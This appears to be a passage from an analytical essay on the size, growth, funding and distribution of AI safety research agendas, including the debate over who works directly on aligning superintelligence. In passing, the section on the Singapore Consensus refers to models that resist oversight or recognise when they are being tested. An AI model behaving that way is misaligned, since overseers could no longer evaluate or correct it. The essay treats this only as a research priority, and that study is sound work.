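The field grew by about 20 per cent a year on both counts, a rate that doubles it in a little under four years. The organisation count gives 21 per cent, but this may be too low because the simplification inflates the early years. The same author estimated that there were about 300 technical researchers in 2022. Growth from 300 to 600 in three years is 26 per cent a year, but the later count also includes organisations that the earlier one missed.

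The number of links in the Arb review is a worse measure of growth. If the field grew by only a fifth in 2025, most of that year's increase from 300 links to 800 came from a more thorough search.

A commenter on the organisation count estimates that the number of people making AI more capable is growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. At 35 per cent, the ratio of safety researchers to those people would fall by about a tenth every year. Arb Research profiles five of the largest companies, and safety teams already make up less than 5 per cent of the staff at each.

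Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of funding by agenda. Arb Research's review doesn't collect totals, but it names funders for most entries and occasionally gives a sum, such as more than $1 million for emergent misalignment. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, is listed under at least 26 of the roughly 70 agendas, and it also paid for the review. If its priorities changed, a large part of the field would be affected. The review doesn't show how large, because it lists a funder the same way whether that funder pays for one researcher or fifty.

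### Does almost nobody work on aligning superintelligence?

In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett published *PSA*, a short post whose current title says that almost nobody is directly working on aligning superintelligence. They had been talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the AI safety community did so. They could name only a few groups:

- the Alignment Research Center
- probably Sequent, an organisation announced the day before
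- the people at Google DeepMind working on agent foundations and some of those working on debate
- scattered individuals, at universities or independent

They ended the list with two question marks. They wrote that most other people in AI safety do indirect work, such as evaluations, control, policy, demonstrations and studying how misalignment arises, though they thought the last might partly count as direct work. They also acknowledged that many people align current models in the hope that those models will help align later ones. They didn't call this division of effort a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment.

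A long reply called this a significant overstatement. Its author estimated that a few hundred people work directly on alignment, on topics including supervising AI, how honesty and cheating generalise, mechanistic interpretability and tests that provoke bad behaviour. Most of this work has aimed at incremental improvements, partly because people hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and continue from there. The author thought that excluding such work just because it might not scale indefinitely would stretch the meaning of "alignment". Even researchers who only detect or measure misalignment may be doing some of the most useful work, and the author might recommend model organisms to someone asking how best to work on alignment.

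The same reply also defended more ambitious work. Its author considers the Alignment Research Center's work some of the most promising on the conceptual difficulties. Incremental methods may break down if AI starts improving very fast, or may never work particularly well. The author thinks machine-learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists underrate foundational work and methods that would scale to any level of ability.

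Someone can believe that incremental work is more likely to matter and still think that more newcomers should look for methods that scale indefinitely. Suppose that 300 people do incremental work and 30 look for such methods, that the two kinds of work are equally tractable, and that incremental work has a 50 per cent chance of mattering compared with 10 per cent for the other. By the marginal-value formula, one more person does twice as much good in the smaller group.

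### How much of the dispute is about words

Most of the numerical disagreement comes from what each side counts.

| What counts as direct alignment work | Rough number of people |
|---|---|
| The groups named in the post | A few dozen |
| Those groups and incremental work on alignment | A few hundred |
| All technical AI safety | 600 or more |

The first figure is a guess. The organisation count lists four people at the Alignment Research Center and eight across the three active agent-foundations groups, and the rest are hard to count. But the two sides could probably agree on roughly how many people work in each group and still disagree about the headline. Nguyen and Barnett later replaced the post's original title, which they called unnecessarily provocative, and added that they had no strong views about where to draw the line.

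Their choice of what to count is hard to defend in detail. One commenter asked why they counted the Alignment Research Center, which works on an ambitious and speculative form of interpretability, but nobody who builds on current interpretability methods. Another questioned why debate counted, arguing that it clearly doesn't scale indefinitely and that it only produces a reward signal, which isn't enough to align a model without some further method or assumption.

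The second commenter also thought that "alignment of superintelligence" could mean either a method that works however capable the AI becomes, or one that works on the first superintelligent systems. Aligning only the first systems may be much easier, and may be enough if they have time to work out how to align their successors. A researcher who needs only that has far more reason to work on current models.

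The disagreement about whether incremental work carries over to superintelligent systems is substantive. One reader gave two arguments that it doesn't, but wasn't sure how far to accept them. The first is that superintelligent systems may be so different from current ones that methods for current systems reveal little. The second is that researchers who want results on current models will tend to choose methods that depend on those models being weak, because those are the easiest to find. The person who wrote the long reply had spent a lot of time on the standard arguments for dismissing incremental work and found them unpersuasive. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that could settle the question. The same reader noted that people inside AI companies may know more about which methods hold up, but also have more reason to be optimistic.

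Some commenters argued from the history of science. One said that theory was in a slump because companies had built capable AI by trial and error, without understanding intelligence, and that alignment was going the same way. Another claimed that nearly all new sciences since the 18th century had begun with trial and error. Others offered two counterexamples: general relativity, which Einstein derived largely from principles, and the atomic bomb. The bomb is a better comparison, because the physicists knew that a chain reaction would grow exponentially past a certain point but had to measure the quantities that determined that point. Neither case shows what to do when the decisive experiment may be catastrophic. One commenter saw this danger as a reason to persist with theory, despite its poor record in fields where nobody can test it.

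### Funders who name what they want

Funders can try to change how researchers are spread across agendas by announcing which topics they will pay for. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical proposals offered $40 million across 21 research areas. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including computing, that pays for 200 researcher-years, or about a third of what a field of 600 people does in a year. Divided equally, each area would get between nine and ten researcher-years, which could roughly double a ten-person agenda for a year but would add only about a tenth to an agenda with 100 people. An equal split would therefore shift the field towards the smaller areas, provided that they have enough good applicants.

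The UK AI Security Institute is both an employer and a funder. It has an estimated 50 people working on evaluations, and Arb Research names it or the British government as a funder of about ten agendas, from removing dangerous knowledge from models to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Its alignment team also does theory. The five to ten people on its "asymptotic guarantees" agenda try to prove that a safety method such as debate would work given enough good data, training and computing power. The institute's Alignment Project funds researchers elsewhere and, like Coefficient Giving's call, sets out the problems the funder thinks are open.

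ARIA has funded narrower and more unusual work. Arb Research lists it as a funder of only four agendas, including Kosoy's. The largest is guaranteed-safe AI, which has between ten and 100 people. Its researchers want AI systems to produce plans or programs with a quantitative guarantee that those plans or programs meet a formal specification. Another is "Scientist AI", Yoshua Bengio's proposal for systems that model the world without pursuing goals, which has at most ten people. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for such work, so public money probably makes more difference here than in a crowded area.

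A lack of money isn't always what keeps an agenda small, however. Kosoy's agenda has four named funders but only an estimated three people working on it. The grants may be small, but it seems at least as likely that few people can do the mathematics it requires.

AE Studio funds its own search for neglected approaches, with about 15 people. It looks for methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make a model both safer and more capable. Developers would adopt such methods without persuasion, and adoption is a weak step in many theories of change. But developers also have a commercial reason to find these methods themselves, so they are less likely to stay neglected than safety methods that add expense or reduce capability.

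### Shared lists of priorities

A list of research directions costs much less than a grant programme, and newcomers already have many to choose from. The Arb Research review points to 18 other reviews and taxonomies. One of the most official lists is the Singapore Consensus, first published in 2025. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies and of government AI institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. The writers compiled proposals from existing reports, sent drafts to the participants, and revised them to reflect points of broad agreement.

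The new edition identifies three urgent needs. The first is preventing and withstanding misuse, such as cyberattacks and sexual abuse images. The second is safety methods for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The third is evaluation, alignment and control methods that still work when a model resists oversight or recognises that it is being tested. For the first time, the edition also has a section on preparing society for failures, because incidents have shown that prevention isn't enough.

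Only one of the document's seven policy areas, loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development, is mainly about alignment. Its priorities include tests that models can't recognize as tests, ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and ways to keep models' written reasoning honest and readable. All three suit researchers who already work on current models.

A process that looks for broad agreement tends to favour work that many people already consider important, so it is a poor way to discover neglected agendas. It can still include small agendas, especially if they have a prominent advocate. For example, the same list recommends non-agentic AI as a guardrail for agents, which is close to what Bengio, a member of the steering committee, has proposed.

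The list is more useful for finding work that competitors can share. Casper and Mindermann compare this to Boeing and Airbus exchanging safety information, and count risk thresholds and some kinds of verification as areas where companies give up little by cooperating. They also point out that in child safety, the science is fairly mature and the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt it, and that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Where adoption is the main obstacle, a researcher who invents another method may add little.

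### Paying, recruiting or publishing

Whether a funder should pay people to move or recruit new ones depends largely on how fast the field grows. Suppose a funder wants to raise theory's share of a 600-person field from 2 per cent to 5 per cent. If the field stops growing, 18 people will have to move from other agendas. If it grows by 20 per cent a year and nobody leaves, it will have about 1,040 people in three years. Theory could then reach 5 per cent without anyone moving, by recruiting 40 of the 440 newcomers, or about 9 per cent.

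Recruiting also avoids the need to persuade existing researchers to change direction, which larger grants did little to achieve in Myers's study. A language-model researcher would have to learn a new field to work on agent foundations, while a mathematician already has much of the training. This supports Wentworth's proposal to recruit people with the technical skill of a physics postdoc. But the 12 theorists would each have to train more than three newcomers over those three years, and newcomers without a mentor may move to whichever agenda can provide one.

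Paying existing researchers to switch agendas makes more sense than recruiting new ones when the two agendas are similar or time is short. Someone who builds probes can probably start work on lie detectors within weeks. If AI might become dangerous in three years, a programme that spends the first two on recruitment and training will come too late.

A list of topics alone is the weakest of the three, since it gives nobody a salary or a mentor. It can still make people more willing to fund or supervise a topic, and it works best as part of a call for proposals. None of the lists comes with evidence that it changed what people worked on. Comparing the growth of listed and unlisted topics before and after publication would be a first test, but listed topics may grow simply because they were already becoming popular when the list was written.

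### Too concentrated or too scattered

The same figures can be used to argue that the field is too concentrated or that it is too scattered. Iterative alignment has more than 500 people, while 18 of the 64 agendas with a headcount have ten or fewer each, or about 50 to 160 in total.

A standard measure of concentration can't settle how concentrated the field is, because the result depends on how the categories are drawn. The measure squares each category's share, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total, which gives the number of equal-sized categories that would be equally concentrated. For the organisation count, the result is about five, but splitting the miscellaneous category into five equal parts raises it to nine.

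Arb Research's review tags agendas by how hard a case they are aimed at. Of the 30 agendas with a definite tag, 14 are aimed at the worst case, ten at a pessimistic case and six at an average one. But iterative alignment, the largest agenda, has no tag, and the review describes it as relying on a series of hopeful assumptions, including that progress will be smooth and that deception will be hard for models. The field therefore looks better prepared for hard cases if we count agendas than if we count the people working on them.

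Many of the large agendas depend on dangerous AI resembling today's language models, so they could all fail if Byrnes is right that it won't. Some of the small agendas may have too few people to make progress, in which case six researchers would do better working on one agenda than split evenly between two.

Better data could distinguish between these possibilities. The most basic need is a count that includes each person once, divides their time between agendas, and keeps the same categories from year to year. Arb Research changes its taxonomy with every edition, which helps readers find current work but makes it hard to see which agendas are growing.

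It would also help to know what happened to agendas after they grew. If doubling the staff of large agendas has produced few extra results that other researchers use, the field is probably too concentrated. If small groups mostly began to make progress only after they reached a certain size, it is too scattered, and funders should merge some of them or back fewer. Someone could check whether agendas would fail together by asking the researchers on each one what would make their work useless and counting how many answers match.

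Funders already have some of the most useful data in their rejected applications. If Coefficient Giving turned down many strong proposals in one of its 21 areas for lack of money, a larger budget would help there. If another area attracted few good proposals, it needs people who can do the work more than a larger budget. Publishing the number of applications and awards in each area would take a funder little effort and would show newcomers where they are most likely to be needed.
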